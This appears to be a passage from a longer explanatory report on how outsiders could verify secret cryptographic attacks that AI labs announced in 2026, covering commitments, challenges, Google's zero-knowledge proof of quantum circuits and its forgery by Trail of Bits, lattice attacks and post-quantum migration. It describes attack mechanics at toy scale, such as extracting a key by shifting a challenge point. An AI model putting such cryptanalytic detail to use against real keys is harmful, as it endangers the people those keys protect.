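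People guessed at the missing details, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected several of their guesses. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Some of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published unrelated papers on lattice cryptography on 30 November.

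An outsider in that week had only the word of the companies and governments involved. Three cryptographic tools could have provided more.

### A dated hash

The easiest tool to use is a commitment. Each company could write up its method, combine the paper with a long random number, post a hash of the result in a public log, and publish the paper and the number once enough systems had switched. Anthropic already does something similar with its ledger of software flaws, but the joint statement includes no hash.

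A hash would prove that the company had a particular document by a particular date. It would stop the company from quietly improving its claim after someone else published a better attack. It wouldn't prove that the two companies worked separately, since they could have shared a draft before either posted anything. Nor would it show that the method works, because the company could hash an incorrect proof too.

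Posting a hash of the paper would give away almost nothing. The companies don't want to reveal when they made their discoveries, but a hash posted on 5 December shows only that the paper existed by then.

The hash would be more useful if other people referred to it. The NSA and the NCSC could each sign a statement that they had examined the document with that hash and found the attack valid. Outsiders would then know that everybody was discussing the same result, which was unclear for several days in December, but they would still have to trust the agencies' mathematics.

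### A challenge from the verifier

A stronger test gives the company a problem that only a real attack could solve. On the 19-point toy curve, a verifier might post the point (16, 4) and ask for its private key. The company replies with 13, and anyone can check that 13G = (16, 4).

The verifier shouldn't choose the key itself, because it could then pass the answer to the company. It can hash a public phrase to a point on the curve instead, so that nobody knows the answer in advance.

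The company should refuse any challenge that doesn't come from a public phrase, which also protects real keys. Suppose (16, 4) is a bank's public key and a dishonest verifier wants the private one. Without this rule, the verifier could add 4G and submit the result, (6, 14), which looks like any other point. The company would answer 17, and the verifier would subtract 4 to get the bank's private key, 13.

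A correct answer proves that the company can break keys of that size, without revealing how. However, it also reveals which algorithm is broken, and the response time sets an upper bound on the work the attack takes. Someone who knows that an attack exists, what it breaks and roughly how much work it takes has a good reason to start looking for it.

The company could hide the target by taking one challenge for each of ten common algorithms and proving in zero knowledge that it had solved at least one. But the proof would still publicly reveal that at least one of the ten was breakable in practice.

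Many serious attacks are also too slow to demonstrate. The best publicly known method takes about 2^(n/2) steps on an n-bit curve. Suppose a new attack took 2^(0.4n). On a 256-bit curve, it would be about 50 million times faster, which would alarm cryptographers. But 10,000 computers each taking a billion steps a second would still need about 20 billion years. On a 160-bit curve, the same computers would need three weeks instead of 3,800 years. A challenge on a smaller curve could therefore reveal the improvement, though the verifier would have to assume that it carries over to larger curves and that the company didn't use more computers than it reported.

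Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. If that means the attack takes enormous resources, the companies may not be able to complete a full-size challenge either.

### Google's proof about a secret circuit

Google faced a similar choice earlier in 2026 and used a zero-knowledge proof. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. One of its two designs takes at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other takes at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

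No such computer exists yet. Babbush and colleagues feared that publishing the designs would help whoever builds one. But they thought bare numbers would look unscientific, and that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. So they kept the designs secret and published a proof that they had them.

The proof covers the most expensive part of the attack, a quantum circuit (a list of operations) that adds two points on the curve. An ordinary computer can simulate this particular kind of circuit, so Google wrote a program to check it:

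1. The program reads the secret circuit and publishes its SHA-256 hash.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test additions.
3. It simulates the circuit on each one and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and gates, and checks them against public limits.

Google ran the program in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly on a secret input. The proofs established the following:

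| | Low-qubit circuit | Low-gate circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Qubits, at most | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli-type gates, at most | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Operations in all, at most | 17 million | 17 million |
| Correct test additions | 9,024 of 9,024 | 9,024 of 9,024 |

A circuit that got more than 1% of additions wrong would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. The attack can tolerate errors in up to 1% of additions, so this bound is enough.

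Generating the tests from the circuit stops Google from choosing easy ones, but it leaves a small loophole. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), which describes an open contest using the same kind of test, explains that a contestant can get new tests by inserting operations that cancel out, which changes the circuit's bytes but not what it does. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 tries. The proof therefore supports the claim that the circuit is right at least 99% of the time, but not that it is always right.

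Readers have to use ordinary arithmetic to get from the gate count for one addition to the count for the whole attack. The attack needs 28 additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates to look up values in a table. For the low-gate circuit, that gives (2,100,000 + 197,000) × 28, or about 64 million gates, which is under the 70 million claimed. Google also estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could find a key in about nine minutes if it did half the work before seeing the public key. That estimate depends on assumptions about future hardware, which the proof doesn't cover.

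Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the statement they proved reveals two features of their method, both common in earlier work. The addition uses a reversible version of an ordinary calculation, and it handles several bits of the multiplier at a time.

### A forged proof and a short-lived secret

In April 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The circuit was fake, but the proof passed Google's original verification.

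The firm had found two bugs in the checking program. The program didn't check that the secret file contained only valid operations, and one invalid code made it run a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. The program also let an operation overwrite its own input, which saved a lot of memory but is impossible on a quantum computer. Google fixed the program, and the company's scientific claims stood.

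The proof system correctly showed that the program had accepted a secret input, but the program should have rejected that input. Outsiders found the bugs because Google had published the code. A company that wanted to prove a claim about a secret attack would need to publish its checking program too, preferably some time before relying on it.

The secret lasted 63 days. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), by André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria, presented two open circuits with slightly more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) quotes Craig Gidney, one of Google's authors, as conceding, "We should just publish openly."

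Gidney's reasons apply to any secret method. Announcing a hidden solution drew more attention to the problem than publishing it would have. Researchers also learned that a solution existed, which can be the hardest part of finding one. And the announcement showed anyone willing to use threats exactly whom to threaten. In this case, the main technique was already in a paper that Google's team had published in October 2025.

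Long, Pender and colleagues had designed circuits below Google's low-gate limits by September (*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, 2026), but they caution that the two teams counted resources differently.

The method didn't stay secret for long, but the proof gave outsiders good evidence for a claim that later turned out to be true. A two-month delay would also be more useful against an attack that works on today's computers than against one that needs a machine nobody has built. The companies' warning that "American labs are not the only research labs" suggests that they don't expect a long delay.

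### What a similar proof would need in December

Google could check its circuit by simulating one addition. An attack on ordinary computers might take far too many steps to run inside a proof, so the company would have to prove that the attack works on a small case. On a 60-bit curve, the imaginary attack with 2^(0.4n) steps would take about 17 million steps, while the usual method would take about a billion.

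The checking program would have to pick the curve using the attack program's hash. Otherwise, the company could choose a curve in advance, spend months computing a table of useful values for it, and hide the table in the secret program. As with a small challenge, the result might not carry over to full-size keys.

The proof system must also be secure against the attack being disclosed. Google's final proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could forge it. Babbush and colleagues call this a practical irony, but they could dismiss the problem because no such computer exists. A company claiming to break elliptic curves on ordinary hardware could not dismiss it, and would do better to use a hash-based proof. However, the hash-based proofs in the software Google used were not zero-knowledge, so Google wrapped them in a zero-knowledge proof that relies on elliptic curves.

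A more basic difficulty is that a zero-knowledge proof hides the method but needs an exact public statement of what it proves. Google was willing to name the curve and the number of gates. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the name of the algorithm, and a useful proof about breaking an algorithm has to identify it at least partly. Of the three tools, only a hash would have let them avoid disclosing more than they did.

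### Telling governments and embedded assessors

In practice, developers show sensitive findings to a few people and rely on them to vouch for the findings. The NSA is well placed to check new mathematics because, according to Soghoian, it says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States. But it also breaks codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with classified access can answer.

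The public confirmations are also less independent than they look. The US agencies made their assessment in consultation with the companies, and the NCSC heard about the discovery from the United States. Whitehouse called the discovery valid, but Martin gives no details of how the NCSC checked it. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details had to promise secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

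Both companies had recently set up another channel. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it was giving staff of the non-profit METR access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The terms differ:

| Who sees the findings | Access | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Private reports from both companies | It consults with the companies on what to disclose and when |
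| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | Independent reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The joint statement mentions close consultation with the government but not with any of these assessors. The assessors specialise in AI systems, so they might need outside cryptographers to judge an attack. They would be better placed to confirm that a model found the attack, and to check how much people helped it and who at the company could see the result, none of which requires publishing the method.

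When the company redacts a report, readers can't tell whether it only deleted text or also changed some. The assessor can let them check by adding a random number to each paragraph, hashing each one, and signing the list of hashes. If the company removes paragraph 7, readers receive its hash and the full text of the other paragraphs, and can check that the signature still matches. A regulator who later sees paragraph 7 can confirm that it is the original. The random numbers stop readers from testing guesses at the missing words against the hash.

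The signature can't show whether the deletion was justified, or whether paragraph 7 contradicts the rest of the report.

### Why written findings are harder to protect than scores

A proof or an enclave can show that a program calculated a score correctly, but no agreed program can calculate whether a weakness is "an immediate threat". That judgement depends on what the attack costs, who could afford it, how soon others will find it, and how fast banks and governments can replace their systems. Experts who knew every detail could still disagree. A zero-knowledge proof therefore has no exact statement to prove, and nobody can average written opinions or add random noise to them as they could with scores.

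A language model in an enclave could read the secret paper and release only a verdict from a fixed list. The attestation would show which model had assessed which paper, but readers would have to trust the model's assessment instead of an official's.

The useful part of a finding is also harder to separate from the dangerous part. A minister can use a total score without seeing the biology questions behind it. But to protect itself, an organisation most needs to know which algorithm is weak, and that is also what an attacker most wants to know.

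Even a carefully worded warning can reveal some of what it withholds. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. He may be wrong, but nobody can say precisely what a page of official prose reveals, whereas Google could do so fairly precisely for its proof.

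The remaining safeguards are encryption, which protects a report only until its readers open it, and trust in those readers. By 4 December, two days after the NSA's notice, Bruce Schneier had written that a reliable source had told him the curve P-256 was broken, though he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. If the source was right, someone who knew about the result had already disclosed it.

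## How new attacks on the mathematics affect these schemes

If P-256 turns out to be weak, the harm will depend on what people have used it for. An attacker who breaks an encryption scheme can read files recorded years earlier as well as new ones. Breaking a signature scheme lets an attacker forge new signatures, but it doesn't affect genuine reports that readers have already checked.

### How long a secret has to last

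The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for deciding when to replace encryption. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years it will take to switch, and z the years until someone can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose the institute needs three years to switch, its questions must stay secret for five years after it sends them, and someone can break the old encryption in seven. Questions it sends in the first two years will stay secret long enough, but the attack will expose those it sends in the third year before their five years are up.

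The value of x varies widely between evaluation results.

| Item | How long it must stay secret | Harm if someone decrypts a copy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Usually months, until publication or the next model | Little |
| Test questions | As long as anyone reuses the test | Little, unless the questions themselves teach something |
| Weapons-related findings | Decades | The instructions may still work |

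Encrypting an old file again with a better method doesn't help, because the eavesdropper still has the first version.

A signature only has to resist forgery until the reader checks it or the signer renews it. Once forgery becomes possible, nobody can tell a genuine old signature from a new fake. Before then, the institute can sign the report again with a stronger scheme, or enter the report's hash in a public log to show that the report existed before anyone could forge the signature. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, gives this difference as the reason companies have introduced post-quantum key exchange faster than post-quantum signatures.

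### Shor's algorithm on the toy curve

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a large quantum computer to break RSA by finding a repeating pattern. The same approach works on elliptic curves. On the 19-point toy curve, suppose the public key is X = (16, 4), so the private key is 13. For any whole numbers a and b, let

f(a, b) = aG + bX.

Since X is 13G, raising a by 13 and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. For example, 2G + 3X and 15G + 2X are both (10, 6). The private key is therefore the size of the step at which f repeats. A quantum computer finds it as follows:

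1. It prepares a superposition, a state that combines all 361 pairs (a, b).
2. It computes f for the whole superposition in one run. Reading the result now would give only one random pair and its point.
3. It applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes most possible outputs cancel out. Only pairs (u, v) with v = 13u modulo 19 remain.
4. It reads one of these pairs, say (5, 8). An ordinary computer divides 8 by 5 modulo 19, which is 8 × 4 = 32, or 13.

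If u is 0, the computer has to repeat the run. Longer keys offer little protection against Shor's algorithm, because the number of operations it needs grows roughly with the cube of the key's length. Going from a 256-bit to a 512-bit curve squares the work of the best publicly known attack on an ordinary computer, but Shor's algorithm needs only about eight times as many operations.

According to the newsletter writer adlrocha in *Google's ZKP-hidden quantum attack*, Google's 2026 estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits cut the required resources by a factor of 20. Such reductions come from better algorithms as well as better hardware, so z can shrink without anyone building a larger machine.

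Government timetables from before December 2026 gave most organisations until 2035 to move to post-quantum cryptography. NIST's draft of November 2024 would forbid elliptic curve signatures and key agreement after 2035. In March 2025 the NCSC told British organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The NSA had already decided that new equipment for US national security systems must generally use post-quantum algorithms from January 2027.

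Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that, after the NSA called in December for a faster switch, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to move "as soon as possible". The 2035 date was already too late for weapons-related findings, because a finding encrypted with an elliptic curve in 2034 might have to stay secret until 2064.

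### The lattice papers of November 2026

Most of the replacements rely on lattices, which now also face a new attack. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models found. One presents a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE.

Each Ring-LWE polynomial has n coefficients, and n is called the ring's degree. The secret in Module-LWE is a short list of k such polynomials, and k is called the rank. NIST based two of its main standards on Module-LWE: ML-KEM, which replaces Diffie-Hellman key agreement, and ML-DSA, which replaces ECDSA. Both use n = 256, and the three versions of ML-KEM have ranks of 2, 3 and 4.

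Anthropic briefed several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), an independent group of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as n^(poly(k) log n), where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank k. At any fixed rank, the running time is quasi-polynomial, n^O(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

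The table compares n^(log₂ n) with a made-up exponential attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps. Both formulas leave out the constants of real attacks, so only their growth rates matter.

| Degree n | 2^(n/2) | n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^256 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^100 |
| 32,768 | 2^16,384 | 2^225 |

The constants are enormous for the current standards. Even under assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation but are still far out of reach. By comparison, Google's design for breaking Bitcoin's curve needs at most 90 million of its most resource-intensive operations, or about 2^26.

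Before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that cryptographers could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes Aaronson's later update that the algorithm's running time is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank. How badly the result affects encryption may therefore depend on whether someone can reduce this dependence on the rank. ML-KEM reaches higher security levels by raising the rank and leaving the degree at 256, so its stronger versions don't move into the parameter range where the new algorithm gains most.

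CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the systems people use easier to break. It recommends continuing the switch to post-quantum cryptography because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support.

The episode strengthened the case for the security of unstructured lattices, such as those in plain LWE. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on them, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. According to Chowdhary, the other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for their security. A failed search can't prove that no attack exists, but this one is stronger evidence because the same models found an attack on structured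 lattices.

CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The attacks are slightly subexponential, meaning the computation they require grows a little more slowly than an exponential in the size of the problem. CIRG does not say how much computation they would require at practical sizes, but they still deserve attention because people can try them without waiting for a quantum computer.

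### What this means for homomorphic encryption

In an encrypted evaluation, the developer receives every ciphertext as a normal part of the test and can keep copies indefinitely. If someone later breaks the institute's key, the developer can read all the questions and the model's answers.

The algorithm exploits a type of ring whose degree is a power of two. ML-KEM and the usual CKKS, BFV and BGV schemes all use this type, but the FHE schemes fit the attack more closely. They use Ring-LWE, whose rank of 1 gives them little protection, and their degrees are far larger. The encrypted language models described earlier use degrees of tens of thousands, compared with 256 for ML-KEM. Ryan says the attack applies to rings of "extremely large degree", and lists 256, 512 and 1,024 as the degrees in the NIST lattice standards.

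This does not mean that FHE is close to being broken. FHE needs a large modulus to leave room for noise, but a larger modulus makes the encryption easier to attack. Designers compensate by raising the degree, which keeps the best conventional attack at around 2^128 steps. The large degree therefore doesn't give FHE a large security margin for the new algorithm to remove, and it increases the computation the new algorithm needs.

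As a rough estimate, suppose the attack takes n^(C log₂ n) steps for some constant C. More than 2^1000 steps at n = 256 means that C is more than 15.6. With the same C, an attack at n = 32,768 would take more than 2^3500 steps. C should be smaller for FHE because the rank is 1 instead of 2, but it would have to fall below about 0.57 for an attack at that size to take fewer than 2^128 steps. However, the formula ignores the modulus and the size of the errors. Ryan warns that both strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and FHE's moduli are far larger than ML-KEM's.

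No FHE research group appears to have published an estimate for its own parameters in the first few days after the release. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) comes closest to a statement from the field. It says that the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten deployed systems, and advises choosing parameter sizes that can withstand advances made with AI. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products.

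FHE designers have usually set parameters as if Ring-LWE were as hard as plain LWE, because nobody knew how to exploit Ring-LWE's extra structure. That reasoning no longer holds in general against quantum computers, though the resulting parameters may still be safe. FHE still seems adequate for test questions that will be out of date in a few years, but it is harder to justify for weapons-related material that must stay secret for decades.

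An earlier scare is a reason not to abandon FHE over a single paper. In April 2024, Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm for LWE itself, and *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* noted that FHE depends on the same problem. Eight days later, Chen acknowledged an error that invalidated the result. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) concluded from the episode, however, that more quantum results were likely, because researchers had spent decades trying to break lattices with ordinary computers but much less time on quantum attacks.

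### Removing the structure from FHE

Researchers told NPR that a relatively simple change to lattice methods could protect against the attack (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Moving to unstructured lattices fits that description for key exchange, but for FHE it would require far more computation.

Suppose a CKKS user keeps the modulus and the total dimension, nk = 32,768, but uses less structure. The last column shows the number of parts in the product of two ciphertexts before relinearisation.

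| Type | Degree | Rank | Numbers per ciphertext | Values it can hold | Parts in a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-LWE | 32,768 | 1 | 65,536 | 16,384 | 3 |
| Module-LWE | 4,096 | 8 | 36,864 | 2,048 | 45 |
| Module-LWE | 256 | 128 | 33,024 | 128 | 8,385 |
| Plain LWE | – | – | 32,769 | 1 | 537 million |

Ring-LWE needs four numbers for each value, the rank-8 version needs 18, and plain LWE needs 32,769. Encrypted inference already takes roughly 19,000 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, so a direct conversion to plain LWE would make it completely impractical. A moderate rank might be a tolerable compromise, but someone would first have to work out how much security it adds.

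Doubling the degree instead would be simpler, but it roughly doubles the size of every ciphertext. Against an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, raising the degree n from 32,768 to 65,536 increases the number of steps from 2^225 to 2^256. With the modulus unchanged, the number of steps in a conventional attack would increase much more, to roughly its square.

TFHE is only a partial exception. Its small ciphertexts usually rely on plain LWE, but its bootstrapping key contains a copy of the LWE key encrypted with a ring-based scheme. An attacker who breaks the ring-based encryption also gets the LWE key. Systems that only add encrypted values avoid the problem, because they need neither bootstrapping nor relinearisation.

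### Replacing signatures and key agreement

Replacing ordinary cryptography costs far less. These options are already available:

| Job | Method | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a report | ECDSA (current) | 64-byte signature, 33-byte public key |
| | ML-DSA-44 | 2,420-byte signature, 1,312-byte public key |
| | SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856-byte signature, 32-byte public key |
| Agree on a key | Elliptic curve (current) | 33 bytes each way |
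| | ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 bytes one way, 1,088 back |
| | FrodoKEM-976 | About 16 kilobytes each way |

ML-DSA and ML-KEM take well under a millisecond on a laptop. SLH-DSA relies only on hashes, and this version takes a few tenths of a second to sign but about a millisecond to verify. The slow signing would be awkward for a busy website but doesn't matter for an evaluation report. An institute could attach both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature in about ten kilobytes, and a forger would then have to break both the lattice-based scheme and the hash-based one.

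Using an established method seems wiser than using a less established one to save a few kilobytes. HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme designed to be compact. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack from July that significantly weakens it. No production system was affected.

For key agreement, CIRG encourages hybrids that combine different kinds of mathematics. The two sides run two exchanges and hash both secrets into one key, which stays safe if either exchange does. A common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. For a weapons-related finding, it would be better to pair ML-KEM with FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices and should resist attack by a quantum computer. This means sending an extra 32 kilobytes, which is justified for a file that has to stay secret until the 2060s.

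Ryan advises people who already use the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a mistake during a rushed change could expose more than the new attack does. The NSA's call for speed concerns systems that haven't yet moved to post-quantum cryptography, so it doesn't conflict with this advice. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they disclosed on 5 December don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

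### Replacing commitments and proofs

Anyone with a quantum computer could find h, the secret number relating G and H, and use it to open an old Pedersen commitment to any score, but they couldn't recover the original score from the commitment. With ElGamal, they could decrypt every score the developers posted, though nobody could change what an old ciphertext contains.

A 32-byte hash can replace a Pedersen commitment to a single score. Developers could use plain LWE to add encrypted scores together, which would take a few kilobytes per score instead of 66 bytes.

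Hashes also need a secret random number. Just before the lattice announcement, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title without one, so that he could later prove he knew the title. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono used two AI models, Gemini and Fable, to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

Pairing-based proofs have to change completely. Their public points include G and τG, from which a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could recover the secret τ. Its owner could then forge proofs, even if every contributor to the original ceremony destroyed their part of the secret. Old proofs would generally still hide the model's weights, but they would no longer be evidence of a score unless someone could show that they predated the attack.

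Hash-based proofs avoid this and can be faster to make, but they take up megabytes instead of kilobytes, and not all of them are zero-knowledge.

### Replacing the keys inside chips

Enclaves depend on elliptic curves in two places. One is the encrypted connection that carries the questions and weights into the enclave. An eavesdropper can record that traffic now and decrypt it later if the curves are broken, so this connection needs post-quantum key agreement first. This is mostly a software change, and Ryan notes that most web servers and browsers already support ML-KEM.

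The other is attestation. Current chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign their attestation reports with ECDSA. The manufacturers' own certificates use ECDSA or, in AMD's case, RSA, and Shor's algorithm breaks both. An attacker who worked out a manufacturer's root private key from its public key could certify chips that don't exist. The effect would be the same as in TEE.fail, but the attacker wouldn't need to open a server.

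Attestation only has to be reliable when the evaluator checks it, so replacing its keys is less urgent than upgrading the encrypted connection. But it will take longer, because the factory builds the first secret into the chip. A manufacturer might be able to add a post-quantum key to some existing chips through a firmware update. It would have to certify that key while the old one is still secure, because afterwards it couldn't tell a genuine chip's request from a forged one. GPUs that can't take the update would need replacing, which would cost far more than handling the few extra kilobytes that post-quantum signatures add to each attestation report.
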